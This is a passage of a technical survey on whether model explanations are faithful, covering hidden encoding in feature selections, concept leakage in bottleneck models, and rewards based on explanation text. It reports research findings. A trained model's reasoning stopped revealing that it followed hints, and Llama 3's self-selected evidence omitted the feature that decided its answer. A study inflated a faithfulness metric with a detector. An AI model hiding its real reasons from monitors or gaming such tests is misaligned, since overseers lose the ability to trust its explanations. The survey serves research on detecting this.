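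During standard training, the reasoning became less and less likely to reveal that the model had followed a hint. With reasoning-only gradients, the share of hint-following responses whose reasoning contained the hinted number levelled off at about 90 percent. That figure has the same weakness as in the arithmetic experiment, but the share that explicitly acknowledged the hint also held steady. Someone monitoring the model trained with reasoning-only gradients would be more likely to catch it following a bad hint, though it followed bad hints as often as the model with standard training.

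## When the explanation carries a hidden code

The losses and masks discussed so far push a prediction to depend on its explanation, but they do not control how the explanation conveys information. A predictor can rely completely on e by treating it as a code, and then the words or pixels a reader sees may have nothing to do with the reasons for the prediction.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using L2X, a method from *Learning to Explain* (2018). L2X trains a generator to select the input features that carry the most information about a response, and a predictor to recover the response from them. Jethani and colleagues applied it to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and let the generator select only one pixel from each image. From that pixel, the predictor identified the right digit 96.0 percent of the time, compared with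 97.8 percent for a classifier given the whole image.

### How one pixel can identify a digit

The brightness of one pixel reveals very little about a digit, but the generator can convey a lot through its choice of pixel. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the generator chooses among 784 positions, and its choice can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The generator sees the whole image, so it can recognise a 7 and then select a pixel at a position that the predictor has learned to associate with 7. Researchers use the term encoding when an explanation passes the predictor information about y that is not part of the explanation's apparent meaning.

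Such a pixel is very nearly sufficient, because its position almost determines the digit. It is complete, because the predictor receives nothing else, and necessary, because a pixel in the place reserved for another digit would have changed the prediction. But a reader would be wrong to take it for the part of the image that looks like a 7.

Joint training makes these codes likely. The loss trains the generator to make selections that lead the predictor to the right answer, while the predictor learns to interpret whatever the generator selects. The loss is equally low whether a selected pixel helps because of what it shows or because of where it is.

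Text also leaves plenty of room for codes. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average 145 words. In a review of that length, the position of a single selected word can carry about 7 bits, while a choice between "positive" and "negative" needs only one. If the generator selects a fifth of the words, the pattern of positions can carry about 100 bits.

### When a code is the optimal solution

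Jethani and colleagues proved that under some conditions, a code is the best solution to the training objective. Their proof covers methods such as that of Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*. INVASE lets the number of selected features vary from input to input and charges a price for each one. If m marks the selected features and R(m) is the price, the loss is

loss = E[−log p(y\*|e) + λR(m)]

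INVASE also trains a baseline network on the full input. This makes the generator's training signal less noisy but does not change the optimum.

The result, Lemma 1 in the paper, has four conditions:

- The label is one of K classes, and the input determines it without any noise.
- The input has D features, with K no greater than D.
- R rises with every additional feature.
- The generator decides on each feature separately, and the predictor receives a special symbol in place of every hidden feature, so it can tell which positions the generator selected.

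At the optimum, the generator then selects at most one feature from any input.

For the proof, we assign a different feature to each class, which is possible because there are at least as many features as classes. The generator works out the class from x and selects the feature assigned to it. The predictor then identifies the class from that feature's position alone, without using its value. The prediction is always right, so −log p(y\*|e) is zero, its minimum. Selecting more features would increase the sparsity penalty without improving the prediction.

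MNIST, with ten classes and 784 features, easily meets the size condition. Real labels are usually noisy, but another lemma in the same paper covers uncertain labels. A generator that selects at most one of 784 features can produce 785 different masks, including the empty one, and the predictor can assign a different probability to each. For a yes-or-no label, the masks can therefore convey any probability to within a tenth of a percentage point.

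The lemmas describe the optimum, which training may not reach. On MNIST, INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation. A method can therefore look better than its flawed objective would suggest, because training failed to exploit the flaw.

### Features that decide which other features matter

A selection can also mislead when every selected feature is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Doctors measure troponin in the blood to detect heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's prospects. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because its level determines which other evidence matters.

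Their Lemma 2 shows that the training objective favours leaving troponin out. Suppose the true rule is a tree in which some features, including troponin, determine the branch, and each branch ends in its own set of features that determines the label. One generator selects all the features along the relevant path, and another selects only those at the end. The predictor can infer the branch from which end features were selected, so both generators let it match p(y|x) exactly. But the generator that omits troponin selects fewer features and so incurs a smaller penalty.

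The proof compares only these two generators, so it shows that omitting troponin is better than including it, but not that the remaining selection is the best. The earlier lemmas imply that a generator could save even more by encoding the whole forecast in one arbitrary position.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others set the label. The label therefore depended on the eleventh feature for every input, but INVASE selected it for only 38 to 47 percent of inputs and L2X for 24 to 62 percent. According to the lemma, they would never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and to a feature limit in L2X that let it select more features than it needed.

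### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers both the pixel and the troponin. Suppose an explanation e shows the values a at a set of positions v. It reveals that the input has those values, and also that the generator chose to show v and not some other set. Let Eᵥ be one if the generator selects v and zero otherwise. Then

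p(y|e) = p(y|xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1)

A method of explanation encodes if, for some share of its explanations greater than zero, y still depends on Eᵥ once we know the values. For those explanations,

p(y|xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ p(y|xᵥ = a)

The right-hand side is what someone could infer from the values if the generator did not select the positions. The left-hand side also includes what they could infer from which positions it selects.

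An artificial example from the paper, translated here into the chest-pain case, illustrates the definition. The troponin level, the heart image and the X-ray are each good or bad with equal probability, independently of one another. If troponin is abnormal, the patient's outcome matches the heart image 90 percent of the time. If it is normal, the outcome matches the X-ray 90 percent of the time. The generator shows whichever image matters and hides the troponin level.

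Suppose it shows a bad heart image. Of all patients with a bad heart image, the share with a bad outcome is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The share is 0.9 among patients for whom the generator selected that image, because the selection reveals that their troponin was abnormal. The two probabilities differ, so the explanation encodes.

Under this definition, a generator that shows the heart image for every patient does not encode, because its choice never varies and so reveals nothing. A generator that picks between the two images by coin toss does not encode either, because its choice is unrelated to the outcome. A method can pass this test and still be useless, as a generator that always shows the patient's hair colour would.

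Jacovi and Goldberg's invented film review, in which "Iran" caused the generator to highlight "disappointed", also fits the definition. The word "disappointed" is some evidence of a negative review. Its selection is further evidence, because the generator would not have selected it without "Iran". If a method does not encode, p(y|e) equals p(y|xᵥ = a), and no predictor can learn more about y from the explanation than from the visible values alone. Puli and colleagues call this "what you see is what you get".

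### Degenerate explanations in text

Researchers who train models to select words call the extreme cases degenerate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that selects a full stop from positive texts and a comma from negative ones. The dash that was enough for a model to classify a beer review as negative may have been a code of this kind. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) lists other possibilities that Jacovi and Goldberg raised, such as selecting words near the beginning of the text for one class only, or varying how many words are selected.

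A reader will notice that a comma can't explain a prediction, but codes made of meaningful words are harder to spot. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a review can read "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A generator might use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlight "terrible" because that word is more common in negative reviews. The highlight looks like a good explanation, even though "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

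Puli and colleagues found encoding in Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They gave it film reviews containing one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to classify the sentiment and select all the words it had based its answer on. For more than 70 percent of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, even though the ending determined which adjective that was. The ending plays the same role as troponin. Nobody had trained this model jointly with a predictor, so encoding does not require two networks that develop a code together, and it is enough for the selection to depend on evidence it leaves out.

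### Training the predictor on random selections

A predictor cannot learn a code if its training examples contain none. Jethani and colleagues therefore hide features at random, tossing a coin for every feature of every training example to decide whether the predictor sees it. If r is the resulting mask, the loss is

loss = E[−log p(y\*|xᵣ)]

The coin tosses are unrelated to the label, so the positions of the visible features give no information about it. The predictor's best output for any visible set v is therefore p(y|xᵥ), the probability of the label given only the values of those features.

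EVAL-X uses such a predictor to test explanations from other methods, and REAL-X builds one into the model. REAL-X's generator learns to select a few features from which this predictor can recover the label. The predictor trains only on random masks, so it never adapts to the generator's choices. The table shows how accurately each method's own predictor and EVAL-X identified MNIST digits from the same selections.

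| Method | Own predictor (%) | EVAL-X (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 84.6 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 42.8 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 7.1 |

The result for L2X is barely better than guessing among ten digits, but the score may be low partly because the evaluator was given an unfamiliar kind of input. An evaluator trained on pixels chosen by coin toss receives about 392 of the 784 pixels each time and practically never receives one alone. L2X must still have used a code, because no single pixel's brightness could reveal the digit so reliably. When the answer is less obvious, though, EVAL-X is less dependable for judging very sparse explanations. On each of the three artificial datasets, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of the eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores, and REAL-X did better than L2X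 and INVASE under both evaluations.

REAL-X also selected the deciding feature for every input in the artificial datasets, but on the first dataset, 10.7 percent of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 percent for INVASE. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. These rankings measure plausibility and are consistent with the scores from EVAL-X.

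### Why a limit on length can bring encoding back

Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. But reaching that score may take more features than a short explanation allows. In the chest-pain example, the score is the average of log₂ p(y|xᵥ), so higher is better:

| What the generator shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
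| Troponin and the image that matters | No | −0.47 |
| Only the image that matters | Yes | −0.64 |
| Always the heart image | No | −0.88 |
| Always troponin | No | −1.00 |

If the generator may show only one feature, the explanation that encodes scores best. A penalty for each feature shown has a similar effect. Adding troponin improves the score by 0.17 bits, so REAL-X would leave it out whenever the penalty per feature is larger than that.

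Puli and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. They limited REAL-X to one feature on artificial data with the same structure, and its selections matched the encoding explanation for at least 80 percent of inputs. They also tried an image task in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X selected one of the two pictures without the colour, matching the encoding explanation on the whole dataset. Random selections prevent a predictor from learning that a certain pixel stands for 7, but a generator can still hide the feature that guided its choice.

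Hsia and colleagues found another gap in EVAL-X. They classified film reviews with an ordinary model, then built each explanation from the predicted label alone, picking the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 83.7 percent accuracy with ten words and 92.4 percent with 100, compared with 92.5 percent for the model itself. Jethani and colleagues had proposed a sharp drop in accuracy as the sign of encoding, and Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10 percent, so neither explanation counted as encoding.

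This does not contradict the proof, which concerns the highest possible log-probability, not accuracy within a tolerance. Whether the explanation is good also depends on what we want from it. Words that are typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X correctly counts them as such. But the procedure selected those words without using the classifier's reasons, so they may not include the words that led the classifier to its answer.

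Puli and colleagues' own remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

score = E[log p(y|xᵥ)] − α I(Eᵥ;y|xᵥ)

The mutual information measures how much the choice of positions reveals about y beyond what the values reveal, and it is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. For the generator that hides troponin, it is about 0.15 bits. An explanation that does not encode never scores below −H(y), which is −1 bit here, so any α above about 2.5 gives the explanation that hides troponin a lower score than every explanation that does not encode. Puli and colleagues set α to 20.

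The weaker the code, the larger α has to be, so a fixed α can be too small to catch a weak code. A large α also magnifies errors in estimating the mutual information, which can give a low score to an explanation that does not encode. Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to evaluate explanations and left training a generator on it to future work.

### A second predictor for the unselected text

If a generator selects only a comma, the rest of the review still contains all the evidence. Some researchers exploit this by adding a second predictor that receives only the unselected text and learns to predict the label from it. The generator then trains to make that predictor fail. With Lₑ for the loss on the selected text and L꜀ for the loss on the rest, the generator's penalty can take the form

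penalty = max(0, Lₑ − L꜀ + h)

The penalty disappears only when the unselected text is worse for prediction than the selected text by a margin of h. Selecting only a comma cannot meet this condition while "wonderful" remains in the rest of the review, so the generator has to include that evidence in e. The penalty also discourages the generator from leaving out redundant evidence, as in the review that called the food delicious and then added "I like it very much".

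The second predictor does not detect the hidden troponin level. Once the generator has selected the image that matters, only the troponin level and the other image remain. In the artificial example, these contain no information about the outcome, so the second predictor can only guess and the penalty is at its minimum. Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR, which evaluates explanations by retraining a model on the unselected features, likewise gives the encoding explanation its best possible score.

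The penalty ensures that the evidence is in e, but it doesn't ensure that the first predictor uses it. A generator could select all the evidence and also add a code to it. If e contains every word of praise plus a comma that stands for "positive", the unselected text is uninformative, but the predictor may still use only the comma.

It matters that the second predictor is a separate network, because a test that relies on the original model's confidence can be manipulated. One common test removes the explanation from the text and measures how much that confidence drops. Hsia and colleagues inflated this measure by adding a detector that recognised texts with the explanation removed and lowered the model's confidence on them. On film reviews, the detector raised the score for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65. The best ordinary method scored 0.38 without the detector. The model's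 accuracy on intact reviews was unchanged.

### Training the parts separately

Holvoet assumes that unfaithful selections come from joint training, and measures them by the gap in accuracy between the jointly trained predictor and an outside predictor that never trained with the generator. The MNIST table shows such gaps, with EVAL-X as the outside predictor. Holvoet also proposes a loss that reduces the gap during training. The choice of outside predictor affects the result, since one trained only on full texts may do badly on fragments simply because they are unfamiliar.

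Training the generator and predictor separately, as in FRESH, prevents the generator from adjusting its selections to what the predictor can decode. This removes the incentive for arbitrary codes such as the single pixel. REAL-X can also be trained in stages, and Jethani and colleagues found that it performed about as well when they trained the predictor first and the generator afterwards as when they trained both together.

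FRESH does not rule out encoding, because a classifier trained on extracted fragments can learn any regularity in how the extractor chose them, whether or not the extractor was trained to produce it. Puli and colleagues construct an attention-based model that predicts as well as possible and gives the highest weight to one of two features, with the value of a third feature determining which one. Highlighting the feature with the highest weight then encodes the third feature's value, even though the model was not trained to produce explanations. FRESH can take its highlights from attention weights, so its final classifier could pick up such a signal.

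### Free text

A generator has far more choices when it writes an explanation than when it selects pixels, and a language model's reasoning could in principle carry information that human readers would miss. Puli and colleagues' definition does not directly apply to written explanations, because it separates the selected values from the act of selecting them, and text that the model writes itself has no such division. They leave the extension to later work.

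The KL penalty that Viteri and colleagues used in Markovian training discourages departures from the original model's writing, whether they introduce a code or improve the reasoning. Suppose a loss adds a tenth of the divergence to −log₂ p(y\*|e). A departure of one bit that turns an even guess between two labels into certainty then adds 0.1 bits to the loss through the penalty and removes one bit from the prediction term. A heavier penalty would discourage codes, but it would discourage useful changes just as much.

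Their test with other models does for free text what EVAL-X does for selected features. Those models never trained with the generator, so they cannot share a private code with it. The test still has the weakness that Hsia and colleagues found. If a model picks a label first and then writes whatever best supports it, other models will recover the label from that text too.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises a related problem with explanations of a network's hidden activations. Some methods treat these explanations as faithful if another network can regenerate the activations from the text, but this test doesn't detect individual false claims. Checks based on recovering an answer have the same limitation, because an explanation with a false reason can still pass if the rest of the text leads readers to the right label.

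## When named concepts carry more than their names

A selected pixel can serve as a code because nothing in training fixes what it should mean. Concept bottleneck models fix the meanings in advance with human labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks. One of the paper's models grades the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. It first estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicts the grade from those estimates alone. Another identifies bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

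The explanation e is now a list of concept values. Here cⱼ is the human label of concept j, and ĉⱼ is the value the generator computes from x and passes to the predictor. The predictor receives only ĉ, but ĉⱼ may still contain more information than the concept's name suggests.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

The training data contain concept labels as well as the correct output y\*. For a classifier, the joint loss is

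loss = −log p(y\*|ĉ) − λ Σⱼ log p(cⱼ|ĉⱼ)

The first term is low when the predictor gets the label right, and the second is low when each ĉⱼ predicts its own concept correctly. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have one unit per concept.

Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two alternatives. In independent training, the generator learns to estimate the concepts and the predictor learns from the human labels, c, so neither adapts to the other. In sequential training, the generator learns the same way, but the predictor then learns from the generator's estimates, ĉ. The knee errors below are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

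| Training | Knee grading error | Bird species error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5 |

Using the concepts lowered accuracy on the bird images but not on the x-rays. Joint training recovered most of the loss because it can adjust the concept values to suit the task.

The design also lets a user correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. Replacing two of the ten knee estimates with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, replacing the estimates with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate. The predictor had evidently learned to rely on something in ĉ that the true values lacked.

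### How a score can separate two species

Suppose two species both have red plumage, and a model scores "red plumage" at 0.91 for every bird of one species and 0.93 for every bird of the other. Both scores round to 1, so a user sees "red plumage: yes" for both. A predictor that receives the unrounded scores can identify the species by checking whether the score is above 0.92.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define concept leakage as the information that the model's concept values carry about the correct label beyond what the true concepts carry:

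leakage = I(y\*;ĉ|c) = H(y\*|c) − H(y\*|ĉ,c)

If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird is red leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The score is sufficient, complete and necessary, like the single pixel that identified a digit, but red plumage cannot distinguish two birds that both have it.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo found a similar case in real photographs. With a reduced list of concepts, their model could not distinguish red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. It could distinguish them once it had the estimated probability of a solid breast pattern, which was below 70 percent for the red-bellied species and higher for the red-headed one.

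### The first demonstrations

Within a year of the paper by Koh and colleagues, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) documented the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They retrained the x-ray model with only one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the x-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. An estimate of a concept should not predict the grade better than the concept itself, so the estimate must have contained other information about the knee. With one of the concepts, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten (0.44 against 0.42).

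Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. The whole bird influenced "wing pattern", and the leg did not influence "leg colour". This also happened with independent training, so it is a separate problem from adapting concepts to the task. The researchers acknowledge that the mapping methods may be unreliable, so this evidence is weaker. The labels may also have contributed. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a model could learn to recognise the species and infer the wing pattern from that.

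Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training does not prevent leakage, although the one-concept experiment suggested it might, since the generator then never learns from y\*. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A predictor trained on the two scores still classified digits as odd or even with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of leakage out of a possible one bit.

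The scores carried this information because a network's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Even when the answer is always "no", the level of confidence gives some information about the digit's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a single number, the digit's position along the main direction of variation in the pixels, could predict odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. The scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" both varied with that position.

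They also tested whether giving a model room for unlabelled concepts would keep the labelled ones free of other information. In artificial data, the target depended on three independent concepts, and the model had labels for two of them. The extra unit, left for the third concept, did not reliably learn it, and the labelled units still carried information about one another.

### Why predicting a concept sets no upper limit

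*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the loss. The concept term requires ĉⱼ to contain enough information to identify cⱼ, but it does not limit what else ĉⱼ contains. ĉⱼ could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the term perfectly. The layer's small number of units does not prevent this, because a single real number can hold a great deal of information.

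Their remedy adds a limit:

loss = −log p(y\*|ĉ) − β Σⱼ log p(cⱼ|ĉⱼ) + γ Σⱼ D(p(ĉⱼ|x)‖q(ĉⱼ|cⱼ))

The weight β plays the role of λ. In the new term, q predicts the concept value from the human label alone. The divergence is zero only if the input affects ĉⱼ solely through cⱼ. The sum of these divergences, averaged over the data, is at least I(y\*;ĉ|c), so driving them to zero removes the leakage.

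The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of one to each concept value, and q is centred on 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For a present concept whose value before noise is μ, the divergence is (μ − 3)²/2 nats. The plumage scores of 0.91 and 0.93 correspond to values of about 2.31 and 2.59 before conversion to probabilities. The penalty pulls both values towards 3, which removes the difference between them. Even before the penalty moves them, the noise hides most of that difference, and the best possible predictor would name the right species only about 55 percent of the time.

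To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known factors or attributes from the concept list. They then estimated how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about these, beyond what the labelled concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with one trained using the strongest penalty they tried.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary (%) | Leakage, penalised (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, penalised (%) |
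|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the two object datasets, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about shape, so the ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that losing this accuracy is not a flaw, because it never depended on the named concepts. The penalty did worse on everyday photographs, where it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed hardly any of the measured leakage.

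Their measure can also miss the leakage that matters most. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5 percent while accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The measure covered the colours of the floor and wall, but the shape must have leaked.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each concept value with its human label directly. Their concepts-task score for concept j is

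max(0, [I(ĉⱼ;y\*) − I(cⱼ;y\*)] / H(y\*))

In the plumage example, the score fully determines which of the two species a bird belongs to, while the true concept gives no information about it, so the result is 1, the maximum. A second measure, the interconcept score, tests whether pairs of concept values share more information than the corresponding pairs of labels.

The concepts-task score can be too low when the model has learned a concept badly. By the chain rule for mutual information,

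I(ĉⱼ;y\*) − I(cⱼ;y\*) = I(y\*;ĉⱼ|cⱼ) − I(y\*;cⱼ|ĉⱼ)

The first term on the right is the leakage for that concept, and the second is the useful information that the model failed to learn. If a model fails to learn half a bit of the concept and leaks half a bit of something else, the score is zero.

Even so, the leakage scores reveal differences that accuracy does not. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the true ones, the first model kept its accuracy, but the second model's fell by 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure of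 concept impurity, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and above about 10 the models began to neglect the task. Leakage was usually worse when the concept list lacked information that the task needed, or when the predictor was too simple, such as a linear layer for a label that depends on combinations of concepts. With too simple a predictor, the generator computes the combinations itself and encodes them in the concept values.

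Another measure comes from Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then compare how well a classifier predicts the label from the true values of the first few concepts and from the model's values for them. In models whose concept labels came from a vision-language model instead of people, they found that accurate concepts did not reliably score well on this and similar measures.

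### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the predictor sees it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the odd-or-even test and found that rounding reduced accuracy from 67.3 to 50.5 percent, about the level expected from guessing.

Rounded values can still leak information under the definition above. Suppose both species are red, but the generator misses the red in half the photographs of one species. A rounded value of 0 then reveals the species. A predictor trained on the generator's outputs could learn this, but one trained independently on human labels could not, so rounding is safest with independent training. Mahinpei and colleagues likewise found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, could capture a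 surprising amount of information about the digits.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists of inputs whose concept is ambiguous. With rounded concepts, accuracy was 51.9 percent. They then ran the generator many times with some of its neurons switched off at random, rounded each result, and gave the predictor the average. Accuracy rose to 95.2 percent, while the odd-or-even test stayed at chance. This gain is also leakage by the formula I(y\*;ĉ|c), since it comes from uncertainty about the concept rather than from the concept's true value. Whether to count it as leakage in practice depends on whether users see the uncertainty and understand that it matters.

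Ragkousis and Parbhoo accept some leakage but confine it. They train a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the true concepts. Where a branch ends with several classes still mixed together, they allow further questions about the unrounded scores of the concepts already used on that branch. They estimate the leakage there from how much each added question reduces entropy, so a user can see which predictions depend on leakage.

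This control gives up most of the accuracy that leakage would provide. On birds, with 45 of the 112 concepts, a tree with rounded concepts was right 46.5 percent of the time, the mixed tree 47.4 percent, and a tree that could use unrounded scores throughout 55.6 percent. An ordinary network without concepts was right 84.4 percent of the time.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models impractical. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can know in advance every concept a task will need. If a list of animal traits omits "scales", a predictor restricted to that list cannot reliably recognise reptiles. The missing information is I(x;y\*|c), and a model can use it only if something other than the named concepts carries it to the predictor.

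Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept value can be split into a part that represents the concept and a remainder, and the split meets two conditions. First, the remainders together, r, must hold the information about the label that the named concepts lack, so I(y\*;r|c) ≈ I(x;y\*|c). Second, the information a concept carries about the label must stay in the part that a user changes when correcting the concept. A correction then has the intended effect and leaves the extra information intact.

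To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the loss that the model would have if a user had corrected every concept. The predictor then receives c and r, and the lowest loss it can reach is

H(y\*|c,r) = H(y\*|c) − I(y\*;r|c)

The data fix H(y\*|c), so training can lower this loss only by raising I(y\*;r|c). This term equals the leakage I(y\*;ĉ|c) when every concept is correct. The proposal therefore increases the quantity that Almudévar and colleagues designed their penalty to remove.

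The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model received those 22 values and 500 unlabelled ones, and was trained with the added loss. It identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts, and it estimated the concepts almost equally well. Correcting its concepts also improved its predictions, whereas corrections did not help this kind of model when it was trained without the added loss. Corrections can therefore be useful despite leakage, contrary to a common claim.

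Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that the two models used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as when the same model is trained twice from different random starting points. This suggests that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way. But the comparison leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller weights. Since the two models estimated the named concepts about equally well, most of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably came from the unlabelled values.

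Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". When a user corrects a concept, the model uses the vector that matches the true value. Both vectors are computed from x, so either can carry extra information. Training with simulated corrections can teach the model to put more information about the label into whichever vector matches the truth. A correction then improves the prediction even if the predictor makes little use of the concept. They found this effect on two of five datasets, including the birds. Corrections are therefore a weaker test of whether a model uses its concepts if the model was trained on them.

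Espinosa Zarlenga grants that a leaky model's concepts only partly explain its predictions, and sets aside the concern that the extra information may include spurious shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. The second argument is mistaken because explaining a model's prediction does not require identifying the correct label. In the independently trained bird model, the 22 values may be too few to identify the species, but they fully determine the model's output. In the leaky model, two birds with the same 22 values can receive different predictions because of information outside the named concepts.

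Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model finds signs of spread in the image and encodes them in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may erase them without knowing. With benign leakage, the signs of spread would survive the correction. The recommendation would probably be better than one based on the listed concepts alone, but the doctor would still see only a tumour grade and could not tell that the recommendation was based on signs of spread. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if the available concepts cannot predict the label well, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model.

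## Rewarding what the explanation says

Bottlenecks, masks and counterfactual losses push the prediction y to follow the explanation e, but exert little control over what e contains. Other objectives score the content of e but do not constrain how the model computes y.

Such a loss can compare the explanation with what annotators wrote or what raters prefer, or with the model's own behaviour. In the second case, the loss rewards an explanation if it helps a reader predict what the model will do on a different input. Both approaches can produce fluent and relevant text, but only the second checks the text against the behaviour of the model it is meant to explain.

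### Text that people write or prefer

The older approach trains on human explanations. If e\* is the sentence that an annotator wrote for the input x, the loss on the explanation is

−log p(e\*|x)

or −log p(e\*|x,y\*) if the generator also receives the label, as it does in the system of Zhou and colleagues. The annotator's sentence is fixed before training starts, so this loss has no term for how the model reaches y. A classifier that responds to the word "wonderful" and one that responds to the length of the review have the same target sentence, and both can reach the lowest possible loss.

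Learning to write explanations may still change how a network computes its labels, because the two tasks share parameters, but the loss does not reward such a change. Hase and Potts describe early work in which Camburu and colleagues used e-SNLI to train models that wrote an explanation before the label. A year later, Camburu and colleagues showed that an inconsequential change to the input could make a model generate two directly contradictory explanations.

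Preference training replaces the annotator's sentence with a judge. The judge is usually a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices between responses and gives each new response a score, r. The language model trains to raise its average score without moving far from the original model, p₀:

maximise E[r(x,e,y)] − β D(p(·|x)‖p₀(·|x))

The reward depends only on the prompt and the text of the response. Two models that write the same response to the same prompt therefore earn the same reward, even if their internal computations differ.

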